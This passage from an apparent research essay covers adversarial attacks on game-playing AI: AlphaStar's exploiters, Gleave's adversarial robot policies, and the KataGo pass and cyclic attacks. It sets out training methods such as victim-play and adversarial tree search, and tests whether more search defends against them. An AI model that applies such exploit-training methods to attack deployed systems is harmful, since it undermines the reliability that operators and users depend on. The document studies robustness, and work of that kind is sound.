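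Without exploiters, AlphaStar's main agents reached an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's logistic formula, the 284-point gain means winning about two in three games against agents trained without exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues by calculating the expected result when each league plays its least exploitable mixture of agents. Leagues scored 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. So exploiters seem to have helped robustness more than average strength, though some of the agents used to measure Elo were league exploiters from the full run.

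In the full run, main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies, including early rushes, that DeepMind had trained separately. This is some evidence that more training made AlphaStar harder to exploit, but the main agents faced repeated attacks during that training, so it doesn't show what longer self-play alone would have done.

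AlphaStar's exploiters may also have missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave each exploiter a specific goal and found that this made it much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

The league's results also bear on the spinning-top hypothesis. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as one would expect near the tip of the top, but the exploiters around them formed many rock-paper-scissors cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 cycles involving at least one exploiter and only about 200 involving main agents alone, where each player in a cycle had to win at least 70% of its games against the next. A sample of main agents alone would therefore have made StarCraft look almost transitive.

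AlphaStar depended on human games. An agent trained without any human data reached an Elo of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used all of it. Copying human players gave AlphaStar strategies that it would probably never have found by random exploration, because building a new kind of army puts an agent at a disadvantage until it learns to control that army.

### AlphaStar on the public server

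In the summer of 2019 AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. The final version won 61 of 90 games: 25 of 30 as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The professional player TLO was rated about 6,336, so AlphaStar was at a professional level but not superhuman.

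Players soon found odd behaviour in replays of games they believed AlphaStar had played. Korzekwa lists agents that trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, and stuck with tactics that were failing. These games were played before DeepMind published its results, and some may have involved weaker versions of AlphaStar. Training against exploiters had taught AlphaStar to guard some of its walls well. Oriol Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that the exploiters were especially responsible for its habit of plugging a gap in a wall with a single unit.

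People who knew the game well said the final version of AlphaStar still had weaknesses. MaNa said in DeepMind's October *AlphaStar* post (2019) that he could still spot some. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft AI, told Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019) describes a rough consensus that it had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and made up for them with very good control of its units. None of these sources gives a figure for how often an informed player could beat it.

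DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity in its Battle.net games so that people would play normally. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. After 50 games, players noticed three accounts with identical game counts and worked out that they were AlphaStar. DeepMind stopped that round of testing and used more accounts for the next.

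In the December matches, TLO and MaNa met a different agent in every game. The Escapist points out that a player who spotted a weakness had no chance to use it against the same agent. Switching agents is a legitimate defence in a game like StarCraft, just as mixing moves is in rock-paper-scissors. But it leaves open how exploitable each agent was, and finding out would take many games against a single agent.

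OpenAI's Arena let people play OpenAI Five repeatedly, but only for four days, and OpenAI then retired the program. DeepMind published AlphaStar's replays but not its trained networks. As a result, nobody outside the two companies could spend months training an opponent against either program.

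## Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo's networks are free to download, so anyone can run a private copy for months and train an opponent against it. Nobody outside OpenAI and DeepMind could do this with OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues began training opponents against KataGo in 2022. The idea for the attack came from research on simulated robots, and DeepMind researchers were applying a similar method to a copy of AlphaZero.

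### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that control simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The new blocker started from scratch, was rewarded only for winning, and had no access to the internals of the runner's network.

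The original blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary did so in 86%. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions instead of standing up, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

The runner's inputs include the positions of its opponent's joints. When Gleave and colleagues replaced these with a fixed, ordinary position, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, so seeing the adversary must have been making it fall. The same change made the runner worse against the original blocker, which now won 78% of the time. Blockers that moved at random or went limp won less than 1% of their games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner.

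Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and got a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

A strong Go program might have been less vulnerable than the robots, which weren't superhuman at anything and didn't search ahead. A slight change in how a robot moves can also make it fall over, whereas a Go program chooses among at most 361 points and a pass, and its search can catch some of the network's mistakes.

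### A learned best response to AlphaZero

If one player's strategy never changes, the other player can treat it as part of the environment, like dice. An ordinary learning program can then look for the best response. Timbers and colleagues did this with AlphaZero's combination of a network and tree search. They changed the search so that it takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's actual policy instead of choosing strong moves for the opponent.

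The first tests of the method used opponents that are easy to analyse. Against players who move at random, the method got at least 95% of the achievable gain in most games. Against crude poker strategies such as always calling, it usually came close to the exact best response.

They then trained it against a replica of AlphaZero for Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the learned best response won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits per move. If the players swapped colours evenly, AlphaZero's exploitability was at least 0.4 without search and at least 0.15 with it.

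The strength of this AlphaZero is uncertain because it never played against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it from chains of results between other programs and players of known rank. Depending on the chain, the estimate for AlphaZero with 800 visits ranges from the world's top 300 to slightly better than any human. So the 65% might not have come against a superhuman program.

### Victim-play and adversarial tree search

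Wang and colleagues gave their attacker what they call grey-box access, which anyone with a copy of KataGo has. It can feed any position into KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it cannot see the weights. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against the fixed victim and trains only on its own turns, because training on the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's value network therefore predicts how often the adversary beats this particular victim, whereas KataGo's predicts who wins when both sides play like KataGo. A position that would be hopeless against a good player can get a high value if KataGo usually misplays it.

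The adversary also needs a different search, because an ordinary one is bad at setting traps. Suppose, hypothetically, that a trap works unless the victim plays one saving move, and that the victim's policy network gives this move a probability of 2%. A search that models the victim as a good player will find the saving move, keep choosing it, and give the trap a low value. Adversarial tree search, or A-MCTS, instead draws the victim's replies from a model of the victim. The victim then misses the saving move in about 98% of visits, so the trap's average value is close to 0.98.

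On the adversary's turns, A-MCTS uses the same kind of PUCT rule as KataGo. Its visit counts and average values exclude unfinished positions where the victim moves next, presumably because the adversary's network never trained on them.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of modelling the victim:

- A-MCTS-S samples the victim's moves from its policy network. This is a very good model of a victim without search, but it makes a victim with search look weaker than it is.
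- A-MCTS-S++ also averages the policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does when it chooses a move. A square board has eight symmetries, so simulating the victim can cost up to eight times as much.
- A-MCTS-R runs a full search for the victim every time the victim's turn comes up in the adversary's tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, this can take about 2.5 million network evaluations per move.

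Both main adversaries were trained with A-MCTS-S, the version that needs less compute, at 600 visits per move. The more accurate A-MCTS-R helped an earlier adversary that was not yet winning reliably, but simulating a victim with thousands of visits at every turn takes too much compute to use in training.

### Starting from random moves

The adversary's network has only 6 blocks of 96 channels and needs roughly one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position as the 2022 KataGo network. It starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the grey-box rule, and might also have produced a slightly better KataGo instead of an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

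A random player loses almost every game against KataGo, and an adversary that always loses can learn little from the results. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the adversary's network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, which the network can learn even from a loss.

The adversary also started against weaker victims. Wang and colleagues trained it against old networks from KataGo's public training history, moving to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. In the longer of their two main runs, they began with an early network the same size as the adversary's. After the adversary learned to beat the 2022 KataGo network when that network played without search, they raised the victim's search in steps, mostly by doubling it, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. For most of these steps, the adversary had to win 75%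 of its games before moving on.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround most of the rest of the board, and leaves some stones inside KataGo's area that human players would consider dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with those stones still on the board. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo gets points for its stones but not for most of the space they enclose, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

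Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

Go players will object that this is a scoring technicality. Human players would remove the scattered stones and count the game as a win for KataGo. Some observers also suspected that KataGo passed early because of settings that make it more pleasant to play against.

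Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off. They add that KataGo had trained with the rules it was playing under, and that its network receives the rules as an input. No other rule set was more common in KataGo's training, although Wu estimated that this one made up only a few percent of it, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting versions with irrelevant differences. The scoring also already removed dead stones from inside any group that the opponent could not capture even if the group's owner always passed.

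KataGo made a real mistake, because it could have played on, captured the stray stones and won. But the mistake was about when to stop playing, and it disappeared with as few as 32 visits per move. On its own, the pass attack would have been weak evidence about superhuman play.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own completely safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

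But the patch introduced another weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. Both players should leave a seki alone and eventually pass. The patched KataGo isn't allowed to pass, so it eventually plays in the seki and loses the group. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, this time starting from an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up sekis. It consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched one.

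### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues also repeated the original attack, starting from random weights, against the patched program. For some time it seemed unlikely to work. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, later recalled that the team had considered cancelling the run but left it going because some GPUs were idle. The win rate jumped a few days later.

Early in training, the adversary beat weak networks that miscounted liberties in all sorts of positions, and the team's Go expert could find no consistent plan in its play. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo would fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to other stones, and the adversary would then capture the whole group. This worked against KataGo without search, but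 hardly ever when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used the attack it became famous for, which targets cyclic groups. It started to win consistently against victims with a lot of search only near 500 million steps.

The finished program, the original cyclic adversary, had these results against the 2022 KataGo network:

| KataGo's settings | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
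|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched, no search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

The adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo, which means the patched version's exploitability is at least about 0.46, out of a maximum of 0.5. The results were similar without the patch, so the adversary was not exploiting something odd about the patched version. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched millions of positions per move.

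Training the original cyclic adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, 14% of the computation used to train the 2022 KataGo network and 109 times that used for the pass attack. Much of this went into computing KataGo's moves at high visit counts. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. A version from roughly halfway through training, after 1,206 GPU-days, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

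### One game, move by move

In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the patched KataGo plays Black against the adversary, with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary plays poorly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's value network gives Black more than a 90% chance of winning, and a strong human playing Black would also be well ahead.

At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in the upper left that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White plays close to the edge, on the second and third lines, leaving the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it tends not to answer White's moves there.

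At move 74, White begins to use the "dead" stones, which Black's stones surround. White then surrounds Black's stones from outside over more than a hundred moves. Black's stones link up into a loop, the cyclic group, around the small white group.

Black can still save the ring until White plays move 189, and would then win by a huge margin. The saving moves are simple, and Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after White's move 189 Black can no longer save the ring. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black never gets close to making up the loss.

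For most of a game like this, KataGo's value network usually puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. Wu suspects that the network cannot count the liberties of a ring properly.

The attackers' online archive, *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), includes ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The losses are so large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, and if the ring survives, the adversary has almost nothing left.

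Wang and colleagues also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it. Some of these failures came from A-MCTS treating KataGo as if it didn't search. The adversary predicted that KataGo would keep ignoring the danger, so it delayed the capture and took something else or nothing. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may not have detected the threat, since most of the moves that saved the ring were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

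### The adversary against amateurs

Tony Wang, one of the researchers behind the attack and a novice at Go, played against the original cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He beat the pass adversary even more easily.

The team then put the original cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu, a weak amateur rank. Kyu ranks run from around 30 for a complete beginner to 1 for a strong club player.

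*Human games*, a page on the attackers' website, points out one flaw in this test. The adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and against people it still used KataGo without search, so it chose moves to exploit KataGo rather than the person it was playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the adversary does badly even against some other versions of KataGo. That seems right, judging by its results, and its moves were poor by any standard from the start of the game.

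The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats novices, but a novice beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot fit this loop, which also counts against the simplest form of the spinning-top hypothesis.

Playing strangely is not enough to beat KataGo reliably. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that imitate the adversary's style superficially, for instance by playing random moves around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves across the diagonal. The edge program won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search. None of the programs did well once KataGo had four visits per move, and they won almost no games against the patched version, even when it played without search.

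### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

To check whether the weakness was an accident of one network's training, Wang and colleagues ran the original cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without any further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. With that much search, an older, weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

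These rates are low, but very high for a 17-kyu player. Someone who won 3.5% of their games against the best human player would be rated about 580 points lower, which is still roughly in the world's top 250.

The low rates could mean that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are better at detecting the danger, but it looks more likely that the adversary is bad at attacking programs other than KataGo. A-MCTS was predicting KataGo's replies, and these programs played different ones. An experienced player who studied the games thinks that the adversary was tuned so closely to KataGo's habits that it left weaknesses KataGo never exploited, and it often blundered even in won positions. Another program with the same blind spot could exploit one of those weaknesses by chance, even if it misjudged its ring as safe.

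### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. His win against Leela Zero is further evidence that the adversary's 6.1% win rate against it reflects the adversary's limits more than Leela Zero's strength.

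Pelrine's method has the same stages as the adversary's. He builds a group inside what will become KataGo's area, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. He has to secure the capture before KataGo's search can detect it, and he needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. In his win against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inside group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

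He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won every time. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had many gaps at move 141. KataGo could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it, but it did neither. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start against KataGo for a roughly even match.

Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and Sai. A person can't memorize one network's replies the way the adversary did, so these wins are the best evidence that the weakness is common to a family of Go programs. Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, which protected later networks against the original cyclic adversary but not against a retrained version of it.

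### Ke Jie on AlphaGo

In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing dumb. The Chinese outlet Sanyan Caijing reports this in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said that researchers had used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and that humans then found they could do the same, even after giving the program nine handicap stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this bug then.

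He may be right, but no one has used the cyclic attack in a game against AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released. The indirect evidence is fairly good, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both follow the design of AlphaGo's successors and both have the weakness. But Master was a different network with its own tendencies in where it played, and Ke would have had only three games to get the attack right.

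Ke also makes the method sound easier than it is. He described playing chaotic moves until the AI, following along, slowly wears itself out. The programs that played random moves around the edge did roughly that, and they failed once KataGo searched a little. Pelrine won because he knew which shape to build and how to complete the trap.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network becomes better than any human at around 128 visits per move. They estimate its rating at 512 visits to be about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the world's top player at the time. Under the Elo formula, that player would win about 2% of games against it. But the estimate assumes that ratings are transitive, and Pelrine won 93% of his games against a KataGo bot.

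The argument for still calling such programs superhuman is that they easily beat the best professionals in normal play. People had used KataGo constantly since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before a machine found it. It is also unknown how exploitable the best humans are, because nobody can run the same test of playing a million games against a professional whose strategy stays fixed.

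However, people can exploit the weakness without a computer's help. Once they have learned the trick, they can win repeatedly, in positions that a beginner would handle correctly. A professional might fall for an unfamiliar trap once, but would be very unlikely to lose 14 games out of 15 to it. It is odd to call a program better than every human at Go when it cannot detect that a third of its stones are about to be captured.

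Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) reports the views of both Gleave, whose team attacked KataGo, and Wu, who programmed it, on whether such systems are superhuman. Gleave said he had wrestled with the question, and that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". They largely agree that the word still applies, but only with a qualification.

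## Whether more search protects a Go program

A KataGo user's simplest response to the cyclic attack is to raise the number of visits per move. This should help if KataGo loses its ring because it examines too few continuations. Wang and colleagues gave the 2022 KataGo network up to ten million visits per move against the original cyclic adversary, which stayed at 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Time per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
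|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | about 1.5 seconds | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 minutes | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | over an hour | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Wang and colleagues give the one-hour figure for high-end consumer hardware, and the other two times assume the same speed. At that speed, KataGo takes about a twentieth of a second to search 128 visits, the number at which it becomes superhuman. The largest search budget is more than a hundred times the one ELF OpenGo used to beat top professionals.

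The drop from 97% to 82% is real. At the 4,096-visit rate, the adversary would have lost one or two games in 50, but it lost nine. The drop from 82% to 72% could easily be chance. The last two rows also differ in thread count. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split the search over 10 threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. More threads usually make KataGo weaker at a fixed number of visits, so it might have done somewhat better with ten million visits in a single thread.

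### Attacks that fade and attacks that persist

A little search stops the pass attack in most games. The pass adversary won all 160 games in one test against the 2022 KataGo network without search, but only 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against versions of KataGo that had learned to resist earlier attacks, and measured how each adversary's win rate changed as KataGo searched more. Their gift adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The superko rule then stops KataGo from recapturing, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The gift adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits per move, but its win rate fell very sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

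The atari and stall adversaries also get weaker as KataGo searches more. The atari adversary surrounds KataGo's ring with stones in atari, meaning they have one liberty left and KataGo could capture them at once. The stall adversary passes for its first few moves. Both use a form of the cyclic attack, so attacking a ring isn't enough to beat a lot of search. But the large-ring adversary, which gets KataGo to build an unusually big, oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move.

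Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more computation at play time. The slowest rise among all the adversaries considered gives an overall measure. Their baseline is the program's results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A program has poor robustness if it needs more extra search to beat an adversary than to beat that copy.

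Converting the adversaries' win rates to Elo points makes them easier to compare. On the usual scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so we can express each fall in an adversary's win rate as the points KataGo gained against that adversary per doubling of its search. For comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that an early KataGo network gains about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or roughly 150 per doubling.

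| Adversary | KataGo version | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 | 82% at 1,000,000 | 45 |
| Original cyclic, retrained | May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
| Continuous | December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| Large-ring | May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
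| a9 | v9 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Atari | v9 | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Stall | v9 | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

(The continuous adversary is another cyclic one. v9 is the 2022 KataGo network after nine rounds of training against new adversaries, and a9 is the last adversary of that series.)

Against the first five adversaries, extra search helps KataGo less than half as much as it normally does. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits would cut the win rate of a copy that stayed at 4,096 visits from 50% to about 3%. The same increase cut the large-ring adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%. Against the atari and stall adversaries, extra search helps KataGo more than it does in ordinary play.

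These rates are rough, because the 17.5% is 7 wins in 40 games and the baseline comes from an older network and partly from extrapolation. But the gap between 70 and 268 is too large for these errors to explain. Tseng and colleagues' own plots show the same division among the attacks, with the strongest adversaries still winning more often than the fixed copy does as KataGo's search grows. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their defended programs has strong inference-compute robustness.

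### The adversary's own search

The gift, atari and stall adversaries used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, so they could have won simply by searching more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search while keeping KataGo at 512 visits. With no search, the three adversaries won 13% to 29% of their games. With 64 visits they won 55% to 91%, and the stall adversary did as well as it had with 600.

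More search helps the original cyclic adversary only up to a point. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best when it used 128 to 600 visits, and using more may have hurt. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the strategy doesn't depend on looking far ahead. It may also be a side effect of the adversary's search method, A-MCTS-S, which treats KataGo as if it didn't search. A longer search then only finds better replies to a version of KataGo that plays without search.

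This error grows with KataGo's search, so part of the fall in the adversary's win rate could come from its bad predictions rather than KataGo's better play. A-MCTS-R removes the error by running KataGo's full search inside the adversary's. It raised the pass adversary's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits from 15% to 88%, though the rate was 8% when KataGo had 16 visits. An older version of the cyclic adversary, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, lost more games as KataGo's search increased, but won every game with A-MCTS-R.

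Simulating even a small part of KataGo's search helps the adversary. Pelrine reviewed the nine games that the original cyclic adversary lost to KataGo with one million visits. In five of them, the adversary had trapped the ring and then let it escape. Wang and colleagues took the last winning position from each of these five games and let the adversary choose again, this time simulating some of KataGo's search. It found a winning move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% (46 of 50) instead of 82%. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than KataGo's one million.

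Timbers and colleagues used the same shortcut against AlphaZero. Their adversary predicted AlphaZero's replies from its policy network alone, even when AlphaZero was searching. The drop in the adversary's win rate from 90% to 65% at 800 visits may therefore overstate how much the search protected AlphaZero.

### Why the search misses the danger

KataGo's value network usually rates the ring as safe until about a move before the adversary captures it. As with AlphaGo's delusions, a search that stops earlier only averages the network's errors. To detect the danger, the search has to follow the right moves almost to the capture, and the policy network may give some of those moves very low priors.

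The PUCT formula shows how long a low prior can delay a search. Suppose that a move has a prior of 0.001, that the search has never tried it, and that its assumed value is 0.5 below the favourite's. With c = 1.1, its exploration bonus after N visits to the position is 1.1 × 0.001 × √N. The search tries the move once this bonus makes up for the gap:

0.0011 × √N = 0.5, so √N ≈ 455 and N ≈ 207,000

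The calculation ignores all other moves and the favourite's own bonus, which is only about 0.002 by then. It also keeps the gap fixed, although the gap would shrink if the search lowered its rating of the favourite. KataGo assumes a gap of at most 0.2 for an untried move, and using 0.2 instead of 0.5 gives about 35,000 visits, as in the first section's example. The KataGo settings that Tseng and colleagues used also let c grow slowly with the number of visits. If c had reached 3, the move would get its first visit after about 28,000, even with a gap of 0.5. However, a first visit evaluates the move only once, and the search has to rate the move highly and keep returning to it before KataGo plays it.

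The delays multiply when the capture takes several such moves. Suppose the adversary needs three moves in a row that each have a prior of 1%, KataGo's replies are obvious, and each of the three looks no worse than the alternatives once the search has tried it. By the earlier example, a search tries a move like this after about 500 visits and then gives it about 1% of the visits to that position. It therefore reaches the first move after 500 visits, the second after about 50,000 and the third after about 5 million. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has published the priors along a real capturing sequence.)

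The adversary's development during training fits this explanation. Before about 500 million training steps, many of its traps left fewer than three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture. Wang and colleagues think this is why the traps failed against 4,096 visits. They later compared 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with moderate search and 25 against KataGo with ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after the last chance in the first group and 8.4 moves after it in the second. The first group came from an older version of the adversary, so the difference probably reflects the newer version's training against stronger search. Shorter traps may also have failed against ten million visits, which would have kept them out of the sample of wins.

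The gift attack can't be hidden from search in the same way, because the damage follows within a small, fixed number of moves after KataGo gives away the two stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that for the attack to work, KataGo has to search that part of the board enough to rate the gift as a good move but not enough to find what comes next, which is harder to arrange as the search grows. Pelrine managed the gift attack by hand when KataGo had one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. According to the attackers' page *Positional adversarial training*, he had the right shapes on the board in those games, but KataGo never offered the gift.

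In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The same page describes a game in which the May 2024 network, with 65,536 visits per move, completed its ring at move 198 and could no longer save it. The large-ring adversary captured the ring at move 233. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

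### How much search fixes

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better. The adversary's predictions get worse, as described above, and KataGo may also build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare building fewer rings to avoiding poisonous mushrooms only because you dislike mushrooms.

To rule out both explanations, they tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine chose ten games that an older version of the adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The number of positions in which KataGo's preferred move was a winning one rose with its search:

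| Visits | Positions solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Ten hand-picked positions are a small sample, and Pelrine favoured ones where the right and wrong moves were clear. The test is still the best evidence that search itself helps, because it doesn't involve the adversary and the ring is already on the board. In six further positions, where the capture was only three moves away, the program solved five with 500,000 visits and the last with 2.5 million.

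Traps set by the fully trained adversary are much harder to escape with more search. Wang and colleagues took five games that the adversary had won against KataGo playing with one million visits. They returned to KataGo's last chance to avoid losing in each game and gave KataGo a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed assumed above, a billion visits take more than four days per move. All five positions come from games KataGo lost, so they show how bad the worst positions are but not how common they are.

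A search that examined every continuation in Go would never make a mistake, but the amount of search needed to protect a program seems impractical. (In card games with hidden information, more search can make a program's choices more predictable and therefore easier to exploit.) If KataGo kept improving against the original cyclic adversary at its average rate between 4,096 and ten million visits, it would need about a trillion visits per move, or more than ten years of computing, to cut the adversary's win rate to 5%. An extrapolation from so few games could be off by a factor of a thousand in either direction, but even a thousandth of that time would be several days per move.

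Wang and colleagues conclude that search is not a practical defence against this attack, and their conclusion holds despite the small samples. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval for ten million visits, 58%, a 17-kyu player wins most of its games against a program that thinks for over an hour per move. Search does offer some protection, since it stops the pass and gift attacks and solves many of the easier ring positions.

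Search may protect KataGo less than the falling curves suggest, because each curve describes one fixed adversary and so gives only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Tseng and colleagues trained all of their later adversaries in the table against victims using at most 512 visits per move, because games take longer to generate when the victim searches more. Their results at 65,536 visits therefore show how well an attack carries over to much more search than it was trained against. Nobody has trained an adversary against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits to see whether 56% is close to the limit.

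When v9 has 4,096 visits, a9 wins 59% of its games against it, while the atari and stall adversaries win only 4% and 5%. A developer who had tested only the atari and stall adversaries would have good reason to think, wrongly, that this much search made v9 safe.

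## Whether bigger and longer-trained networks are harder to exploit

More search can work around a network's errors, but a bigger network or longer training might remove them. Researchers can test this by trying the same attack on old and new checkpoints (saved copies) of KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues compared three checkpoints (cp39, cp127 and the 2022 KataGo network) and later attacked a larger network from December 2022.

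| Network | Blocks × channels | Parameters | Training positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cp39 | 6 × 96 | 1 million | 6.6 million |
| cp127 | 20 × 256 | 23 million | 1.2 billion |
| 2022 KataGo network | 40 × 256 | 47 million | 2.9 billion |
| 60-block network | 60 × 320 | about 110 million | 3.1 billion |

(Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The 110 million is an estimate, which assumes that they grow with the number of blocks and the square of the number of channels.)

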